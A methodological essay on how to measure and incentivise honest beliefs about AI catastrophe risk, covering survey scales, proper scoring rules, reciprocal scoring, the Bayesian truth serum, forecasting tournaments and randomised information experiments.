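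The most common instrument is the agreement scale, on which people rate a statement from, say, 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A scale's name does not reliably describe what it measures. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano that used a scale called "p(doom)", the usual nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But participants rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. A person who puts the risk at 5% could agree or disagree with that statement, depending on temperament.

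Averaging responses to several statements can hide a change in the belief of interest. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures perceived risk by averaging four seven-point items. One says that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three say that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the US, or future generations. The average rises by one point whether a respondent moves four points on extinction alone or one point on every item.

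Some scales also combine risks and benefits in a single answer. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents placed AI between "always an opportunity" (1) and "always a risk" (7). Someone who comes to expect both more cures and more danger from AI might still answer 4. Respondents answered separate questions about how predictable AI's consequences are and whether AI requires regulation, so researchers could still detect a change in support for regulation on its own.

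Asking separately about a risk's likelihood and its impact is worth the extra time, because a single question about how serious the risk is would mix the two judgements in unknown proportions. The *Topline questionnaire* from the Centre for the Governance of AI's US survey, published in 2019, asked about both for several global risks over ten years. About 63% of respondents put the chance of major natural disasters above 60%, compared with 33% for the use of weapons of mass destruction. But 38% thought the weapons would have a catastrophic impact, compared with 27% for natural disasters. For harmful consequences of AI, 28% put the chance above 60% and 15% thought the impact would be catastrophic.

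*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports a survey that asked students to rate how important it is to consider P(doom) when using or developing AI, and to estimate P(doom). The importance question was compulsory and 862 students answered it, but only 664 gave an estimate. If the students who gave no estimate are the least certain, an analysis of the estimates leaves out the people whose beliefs new information might change most.

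*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI on six themes using maximum difference scaling, a ranking method that makes people choose between options. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, so each message appeared about three times per person. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

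The method avoids distortion from people who rate everything highly, but it can only give relative results. If an article made all 18 messages twice as compelling, the scores would stay the same. Any rise for one theme also forces a fall for another, which makes rankings unsuitable for testing whether one worry crowds out another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no such crowding out in their experimental study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, but a forced ranking would have made any rise in concern about existential risk appear as a fall in concern about other harms.

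### Prompted and unprompted concern

When Rethink Priorities asked British adults an open question about the three likely causes of human extinction, an estimated 9% named AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots. Climate change was more common in the open question, where 58% named it, than in the list, where 38% chose it.

This is partly because nearly everyone filled all three blanks in the open question, while YouGov's respondents apparently picked about two causes on average. That difference should have lowered every figure in the YouGov poll, which makes the higher figure for AI more striking. As a share of all answers, AI rises from about 3% in the open question to between 8% and 9% in the YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but leave it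 out for fear of looking silly.

Another problem with limiting people to three answers is that whether they name AI can depend on what else they name. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI, though the party's manifesto did not raise it as a concern. Rethink Priorities points out that these voters were less likely to name climate change, which may have left room for AI among their three answers.

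The gap appears in other countries too. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, unprompted respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. But they also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. When respondents chose negative impacts from a list, the use of data without consent came in the top three, but in the open question privacy accounted for 4.0% of answers and training data for 1.1%.

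O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets, but the figure depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though many philosophers would count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the three together cover at most 8.4%. These percentages are compatible with the higher figures from the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

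### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have tried to explain why some risks worry people more than their death tolls would suggest. In the psychometric paradigm, associated above all with Paul Slovic, people rate many hazards on characteristics such as how new, controllable and deadly they are, and researchers look for characteristics that go together. Slovic found two main groups. Hazards high in "dread" feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while those high in "unknown" risk are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted governments to regulate it.

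An AI catastrophe plausibly scores high on both. A clear article on how AI systems work might therefore reduce readers' worry by making the systems more familiar, even while raising their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening too, and the psychometric paradigm attributes this to characteristics the hazards share. It helps to ask participants about another frightening technology, such as engineered viruses, before and after they read an essay about AI. If their worry about viruses rises as much as their worry about AI, the essay has probably made them more anxious in general.

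### Donations and petitions

People find it easier to say they would act than to act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but their participants only compared messages. Questions about public spending have a similar weakness. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income goes to reducing extinction risk and what share should. The median answers were 2% and 11%. The world spends about 2% of its income on its armed forces, so few respondents can have had a realistic sum in mind.

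In a behavioural measure, participants have to give up something, such as money, to show support. For example, a researcher can pay every participant a $5 bonus and let them give any part of it to a charity working on AI risk. Suppose people who read an essay give $1.40 on average and people who read nothing give $1.00. The extra 40 cents could come from a higher estimate of the risk, a stronger moral judgement, more trust in the charity, or greater generosity. Offering half the participants a children's hospital instead would test for generosity, since the essay should increase donations to the hospital only if it makes people more generous in general.

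Petitions are cheaper to study, but each person either signs or doesn't, so each response carries little information. If an essay raised the share who sign from 10% to 13%, a researcher would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. People may also refuse because they dislike giving their name, or sign because they think the researcher is watching. Donations and signatures show whether a text affects behavior, but researchers still need to ask people about their beliefs.

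### Checking a scale

Before using a scale, researchers check its reliability, meaning how far its scores are free of random error. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the items go together. If the items vary equally, then for k items with an average correlation of r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long scale can have a high alpha, and so look reliable, while covering several different things. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, but 21 items give 0.90 even if their average correlation is only 0.3. The AI Anxiety Scale, a common questionnaire, has 21 items. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* reports an alpha of 0.952 for it in a sample of music students, but the items cover four separate topics, which are learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its wider social risks,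 and humanlike machines. Eight of the 21 are about learning, so a student who became convinced that AI might kill everyone could score almost the same as before.

Researchers use factor analysis to test whether items measure one thing. It estimates how many underlying attitudes are needed to explain the correlations between answers. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* applies it to six items about losing one's job to AI. A model with separate factors for likelihood and severity fitted well, with an RMSEA (a measure of error) of 0.05, while a one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32. Statisticians usually want a value below about 0.08. Respondents evidently distinguished how likely job loss was from how bad it would be, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't do the same for extinction.

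Scales sometimes fail this test in a new population. The ATTARI-12 is meant to measure one general attitude to AI across thoughts, feelings and behaviour. But Juranek's *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* found that a single factor did not adequately fit the answers of 332 Polish participants.

A scale can also have good statistics even when its wording doesn't match the concept. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat* defines perceived threat as a judgement about consequences, distinct from fear. The five items measuring it have an alpha of 0.934, but the sample item begins "I am concerned that", which seems to invite people to report a feeling.

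Recent validated scales mostly measure attitudes towards AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* (2025) tested 96 candidate items on 604 Americans and kept eight positive and eight negative ones. It dropped items that people with the same overall attitude answered differently depending on their group. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026) tested a ten-item scale on 1,406 people in the UK. Either scale would be useful for describing participants at the start of a study, for instance to see whether people who already dislike AI respond differently to an essay, but researchers would still need to ask about catastrophe directly.

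A before-and-after study also needs to check that the scale means the same thing both times. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test in steps whether the items form the same groups, whether each item is equally sensitive to the underlying attitude, whether people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each item, and whether the random error is equal. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version*, on a scale of attitudes to large language models, reports that all four held between light and heavy users in a sample of 576. This supports comparing those groups, but reading an essay can change how people understand the questions in a way that ordinary use of the models doesn't.

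Suppose a participant rates the harmfulness of chatbots at 3 out of 7 and that of superhuman AI at 6, and never changes either opinion. Before reading an essay on superhuman systems, she takes "AI" to mean chatbots. Afterward, she takes it to mean superhuman systems, so her answer to "AI is harmful" rises from 3 to 6. If the essay shifts answers to every item on the scale by a similar amount, the invariance tests will not detect this change in meaning, because the pattern among the items stays the same. The researcher can reduce the risk by stating in each item, both times, which kind of AI it refers to.

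## Rewarding honest forecasts of events that cannot be checked in time

People who answer a survey about AI risk gain nothing by thinking carefully, and they can exaggerate to make a point without penalty. Researchers who study elections or the weather can address this by paying for accuracy once they know the outcome. Those who study extinction risk can't wait that long, so they reward something else, such as accurate forecasts of the next year's events or of other people's opinions. In a study of updating, some of these substitutes give participants a reason to hide a real change of belief.

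### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which a researcher can convert into money. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, describes a seemingly fair rule that rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying so, but 0.80 points for saying the event is certain.

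Proper scoring rules, which meteorologists developed in the 1950s according to Witkowski et al. (2021), remove this reward for exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For someone who believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

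The participant can't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only if r equals p. An honest report therefore gives the best expected score, and a false report worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from the participant's actual belief.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Its expected value is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is also lowest when r equals p. The cost of a false report is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). The two rules treat small probabilities very differently:

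| True belief | Report | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 1 in 30 million | 0.0001 | 0.1162 |

The Brier score penalizes understating a 1% risk tenfold less than it penalizes saying 51% instead of 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold understatement about 70 times more than the one-point error. If a researcher pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, a participant who believes the risk is 1% but answers "1 in 30 million" loses one cent on average.

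The logarithmic score is better suited to rare events, but the penalty for answering 0% is infinite if the event happens. Researchers therefore have to cap the penalty. If they do this by treating every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, participants have no reason to distinguish between lower probabilities.

Researchers often give prizes only to the most accurate participants, which can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose 400 people all believe an event has a 1% chance. If they all report 1%, they share the prize, but one who reports 0% instead can expect to win it outright 99 times in 100. Witkowski et al. design competitions in which honesty remains the best strategy.

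### Nobody collects on extinction

Suppose a researcher promises to pay participants in 2101 according to the Brier scores of their forecasts. If humanity survives, a participant who reported a 25% risk of extinction will receive $93.75, while one who reported 0% will receive $100. If humanity doesn't survive, neither will receive anything. A participant interested only in the money therefore does best by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. The delay weakens the incentive further, since at 3% interest $100 paid in 2101 is worth about $11 today.

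A researcher could instead pay worried participants now and have them repay more later if humanity survives. If money in a bank would double by 2050, someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction before then should be willing to take $100 now and owe up to $267, because they see only a 75% chance of having to repay it. But a person who sees no risk might accept the same terms because they need the cash.

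### Paying for nearer questions

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers of the 2022 tournament promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts, so the prizes may have encouraged effort, but they gave nobody a reason to be honest about 2100. A participant who wanted to raise the alarm could answer the 2024 questions carefully and then enter 60% for extinction by 2100 without reducing their chance of a prize.

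Asking about the catastrophe itself with an earlier deadline doesn't help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered separately for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

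| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute will soon know whether a catastrophe happened by 2030, but it can score only the forecasts for the kind of progress that actually occurs. Under Brier scoring, a panelist who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.08% also loses less than a cent, in expectation, on a $100 payment. If no catastrophe happens, which the panelists think very likely, the lowest forecast will score best even if it was far too low.

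More common events are easier to score but less informative about extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. But some panelists expected such an event to trigger protective rules before anything worse happened, so the same accident could raise one person's forecast of catastrophe and lower another's.

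The exact wording of a question can also determine which forecasts turn out to be right. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

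### Paying people to predict other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward forecasts without knowing the outcome. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two independent groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Researchers can pay as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question concerns the next century.

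To explain why this might produce honest forecasts, they imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. The three win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model, and any of these would win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do the work too.

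Serious work on AI risk doesn't lead everyone to the same answer, as the tournament's months of debate showed. What happens then follows from a formal model in the same paper, in which a forecaster gives some weight to being right (α) and some to matching the others (π). The best report is:

(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to agree will report their own estimate, but the payment rewards conformity when the forecaster expects them to disagree. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20%, expects the others to say 3%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right will report 7.25%. Someone who cares only about the prize will report 3%.

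Karger and colleagues discuss this problem and three others: laziness, cheating by friends on opposite teams, and information that only one group has. They suggest using forecasters with good track records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased, and large teams, so that useful information rarely stays private. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time.

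Large teams don't solve the problem in a persuasion experiment, because the researcher deliberately gives some participants information that others lack. Suppose a participant moves from 5% to 12% after reading an assigned essay, but knows the other group hasn't read it. Her best prediction of their median doesn't change, so recording only that prediction would miss her whole update. If both groups read the essay, her prediction will reflect how she thinks it affects other people. Researchers who use reciprocal scoring should therefore also ask for each person's own forecast, even though they can't score it.

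In a test of the method, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three payment rules. They asked them ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the Brier score, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had a lottery. The errors below are on a scale where the control group's mean is zero, and lower is better:

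| Group | Participants | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Participants forecast more accurately with either kind of accuracy prize than with the lottery. On the main measure, the central forecast, the reciprocal scoring group was about as accurate as the Brier score group. The Brier group was more accurate when participants also had to say how high or low the outcome might plausibly be (p = 0.03), so the claim that the methods are equally accurate holds only for the main measure.

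These questions also suited the method, because a good guess of what superforecasters predict for oil prices is roughly a good guess of oil prices. For extinction by 2100, however, participants would have aimed for 1% if the panel were made up of the tournament's superforecasters and 6% if it were made up of its experts.

LEAP uses a related approach, in which the panel's own future opinion decides the outcome. In April and May 2026 it asked how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defined this as AI that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%. Another question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.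 Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the panel's report, defended this format in an online discussion on the grounds that it lets the Institute reward accurate answers.

However, the answers are harder to interpret. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if progress is slower. That person should answer 22%. So should someone who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.

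### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced in 2004, pays people for their own opinions when nobody can check them. Each participant gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so it scores well if it is more common than predicted. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

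The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone believes that either 10% or 50% of the population is worried about AI, and considers both equally likely. A worried person is five times as likely to come from the more worried population, so she gives that possibility a probability of 5/6 and predicts that 43% are worried. By the same reasoning, someone who isn't worried predicts 24%. If everyone else is honest and the sample is large, their expected scores are:

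| Participant's true opinion | Answers "worried" | Answers "not worried" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Not worried | −0.45 | +0.03 |

Both do better by answering honestly. An unpopular answer can still score well if people expected it to be even less popular. But if many worried people hide their opinion and respondents don't account for this in their predictions, "worried" becomes rarer than expected, and anyone who still gives that answer loses points.

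The calculation also assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about the population. Karger and colleagues report that tournament participants who were very concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts. Under the truth serum, such overestimates would make high answers less common than expected, so concerned participants would lose points for being honest. With feedback after each round, they might learn to give lower numbers.

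In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues describe choice-matching, a later variant of Prelec's method in which a participant's score depends partly on the predictions of people who gave the same answer. Participants therefore have a reason to give their true opinion if they expect people who share it to predict best. Karger and colleagues also cite a study in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest.

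Honesty is enough for research on updating, because the researcher wants to know what participants believe, whether or not they are right. But the method works with a short list of answers, so it can miss a sceptic's update, just as a survey with coarse ranges can.

### When the payment distorts the answer

All these methods assume that participants understand the payment and respond to it as theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this assumption with the binarized scoring rule, a popular method that turns the Brier score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Even people who dislike risk should then do best by reporting honestly.

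Researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that probability. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. All the students knew that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, but only some saw the exact chances for each answer.

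Students who saw the exact chances of winning gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability was not 50%, students who saw the chances moved their answer toward 50% in 28.3% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the others. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers only to 32.5%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirmed the shift toward 50%.

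The payment table helps explain this. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked, and some students said they chose it for that reason. Small departures from honesty also barely reduce the chance of winning. A student who knew the probability was 80% had an 84% chance of winning with an honest answer and an 83% chance if they said 70%. Reporting an 11% chance of AI catastrophe instead of an honest 1% would lower the chance of winning by the same one percentage point, though it makes the risk look eleven times as large.

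Reports pulled toward 50% can make updates look much smaller than they are. If a participant's belief moves from 2% to 10%, their odds rise 5.4-fold. But if they report a number halfway between their belief and 50% both times, the researcher sees a change from 26% to 30%, a 1.2-fold rise. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the distortion also shrinks the difference between readers and non-readers.

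Online studies may work just as well without paying for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule and another complex payment method with simply asking. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by CRC TRR 190, the research network behind the paper, reports that neither method made answers more accurate on average and that both took participants longer. The binarized rule produced larger systematic errors than simply asking, even among participants who were good with numbers.

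Participants in these experiments had no reason to lie about an urn, but people with strong opinions about AI may want to influence headlines. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which payment improved accuracy. A sensible compromise is to pay a flat fee for the forecast of catastrophe and a small bonus for nearer questions, tell participants that honest answers give them the best chance of the bonus, and show them the formula if they ask. Only one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the payment details asked for them.

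### Near-term accuracy and forecasts for 2100

Even if researchers can't reward honesty about 2100, they might learn whose forecasts to trust from questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament report covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

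| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these four pieces of evidence were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four could follow from the single fact that language models improved quickly, in which case the ratio is closer to 2 or 4 to 1. The evidence also concerns the speed of AI progress, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

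Experts may also expect too much change in their own fields. On the resolved questions about climate technology, they were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

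The Institute also found no significant correlation between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about any long-run risk. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number needed at around 100, and the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) suggest that even 100 may not reliably identify the best forecasters. If the true correlation were 0.25 but only 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill, the expected measured correlation would be about 0.14, which is too small to be statistically significant with the tournament's 169 participants.

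A strong correlation wouldn't settle the matter either. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That algorithm would give human extinction a probability of zero, whatever the actual risk. If 38 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 68% chance that none occurred. In that case, a forecaster who had said 0.1% for each would outscore one who had correctly said 1%.

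LEAP provides more near-term questions about AI. In its spring 2026 wave, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

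The same wave repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the panel had no comparison group, it can't show what caused the increases.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but describes extending track records to distant questions as an open problem. The 2022 tournament's next set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Researchers will be able to partly test whether track records extend to distant questions by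 checking whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. If they were, that would be a reason to trust good forecasters eight years ahead, but 2100 was 78 years away when they made their forecasts.

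## Assigning information at random

An information experiment tests whether a particular text changes people's answers to a question. The researcher randomly assigns each participant a text and asks for a forecast before and after they read it. Economists have used this design to study expectations about inflation, house prices and recessions. Studies of texts about AI risk include a pilot with 100 participants and a set of three experiments with 10,800.

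### The regression

The standard analysis is a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts people's second forecasts:

second forecast = a + b × arm + c × first forecast + error

Here "arm" is 1 for people who received the essay and 0 for people who didn't. The coefficient b estimates the essay's average effect, and c measures how closely second forecasts follow first ones.

Suppose the readers happened to start higher, and went from 12% to 17% on average while the others went from 10% to 11%. The second forecasts differ by 6 points, but the first forecasts already differed by 2. Comparing the changes gives 5 − 1 = 4 points. This overcorrects if part of the original gap came from slips and passing moods, which would have faded by the second forecast. If c is 0.8, only 1.6 points of the gap would have remained, and the estimated effect is 4.4 points.

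Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, warn that participants who are asked the same question twice may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and that those who read nothing in between may be confused to see the question again. They also cite an experiment on recession risk in which asking for a first forecast made no significant difference to how much people updated their beliefs.

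One remedy is to ask a related but different question the second time. The survey in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a scenario in which a city employee uses AI to help draft a memo. The memo is about renovations before the reading and about supply budgeting afterward. The regression still works, because the first answer only has to predict the second, but the researcher can no longer subtract the first answer from the second.

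### What the comparison group reads

The coefficient b compares the essay with whatever the other group received, so the choice of control determines what the experiment measures. Imagine that people who read an essay warning of AI catastrophe give an average second forecast of 16%, and that three other groups had the same average first forecast:

| Comparison group | Second forecast | Difference from the essay group | What the difference estimates |
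|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 11% | 5 points | The effect of getting the essay instead of nothing |
| Article on beekeeping | 12% | 4 points | The effect of the essay beyond that of reading an unrelated text |
| Essay arguing that the risk is small | 8% | 8 points | The effect of getting one essay instead of the other |

Comparing people who read the essay with people given no text shows what would happen if a campaign sent people the essay. But any difference may not be due only to the reasons the essay gives, since reading it also takes ten minutes, makes people think about AI and may upset them. Giving the comparison group an article on beekeeping controls for the time spent reading. An article on AI in medicine would also control for thinking about AI, but it might lower people's forecasts by reminding them of the benefits.

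If the control group reads an opposing essay, both groups think about catastrophe and read arguments about it. Haaland and colleagues call a group that receives different information an active control, and they argue that side effects such as emotional reactions should be similar in both groups. But the 8-point difference between the groups doesn't show how much each essay changed forecasts. In the table, the warning raised forecasts by 5 points and the reassurance lowered them by 3, compared with no text. The difference would be the same if the warning had no effect and the reassurance lowered forecasts by 8 points. Adding a no-text group would distinguish these cases.

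Researchers can't always find truthful information that could move beliefs in either direction, but the 2022 tournament produced two suitable forecasts of extinction from any cause. Researchers could show one group the superforecasters' forecast of 1% and another group the experts' forecast of 6%.

### The learning rate

When the information is a number, a researcher can measure how far each participant moved toward it:

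learning rate = (second forecast − first forecast) / (number shown − first forecast)

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, hears that experts put it at 5%, and moves to 14%. They have covered 6 of the 15 points, so their learning rate is 0.4. A rate of 0 means the person didn't move, and a rate of 1 means they adopted the experts' number. If similar people who saw no number drifted from 20% to 19%, only 5 of the 6 points are due to the information, and the rate is 0.33. The rate also depends on the scale. In log-odds, moving from 20% to 14% covers only 0.28 of the distance to 5%, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

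Researchers can't calculate a learning rate for an essay that gives readers no number to move toward. If someone goes from 5% to 9% after reading about why advanced AI might resist being switched off, the numerator is 4 points, but there is no denominator. The author's own forecast can't serve as the target, since readers may not know it, and someone can accept an argument completely while thinking it should change their forecast only a little. Responses to an essay that also quotes experts' forecasts are even harder to interpret, because the argument might move a reader at 20% up while the experts' 5% moves them down.

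Estimating learning rates also shows updates that cancel out in the average. Suppose half the participants start at 1% and half at 9%, and everyone learns that experts say 5% and has a learning rate of 0.4. The first half rise to 2.6% and the second half fall to 7.4%. The average effect is zero, though every participant updated. The researcher can detect these updates by adding the term arm × (5% − first forecast) to the regression, because its coefficient estimates the learning rate.

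If people update at different rates, this coefficient mostly reflects those who started far from the number. In the simplest version of the regression, each person's weight is the square of their distance from the number, so someone who started at 45% would count 1,600 times as much as someone who started at 6%.

Showing two groups different numbers avoids another weakness of the no-text control, where people who already agree with the experts have no reason to change their forecasts. With a learning rate of 0.4, people who see 6% end up 2 points higher than similar people who see 1%, whatever their first forecast was. The comparison therefore measures updating even among people whose first forecasts were close to one of the numbers.

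A number far from people's own forecasts gives them more room to update, but they may not believe it. The source also matters. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which people updated more on information about ethnic discrimination when it came from experts than from ordinary people. In a study of AI, some participants will assume that "experts" work for AI companies, so it is worth asking participants at the end how credible they found the information.

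Information may also change people's beliefs about things it doesn't cover. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, call this cross-learning. In their example, people who read about immigrants' effect on the labour market also changed their beliefs about the fiscal cost of immigration. Someone who hears that experts take extinction seriously may similarly conclude that powerful AI will arrive sooner. Asking participants when they expect powerful AI, before and after they receive the information, would show whether their expectations changed.

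### From beliefs to donations

Some researchers want to know whether people who become more worried also give more money to prevent a catastrophe. Because they can't assign worry at random, they randomly assign information that changes it. They divide the information's effect on donations by its effect on forecasts, usually with two-stage least squares. If an essay raises forecasts by 4 points and donations by 40 cents, the estimate is 10 cents per point. This method assumes that the essay affects donations only through forecasts. That assumption would be false if the essay also changed how bad readers think extinction would be.

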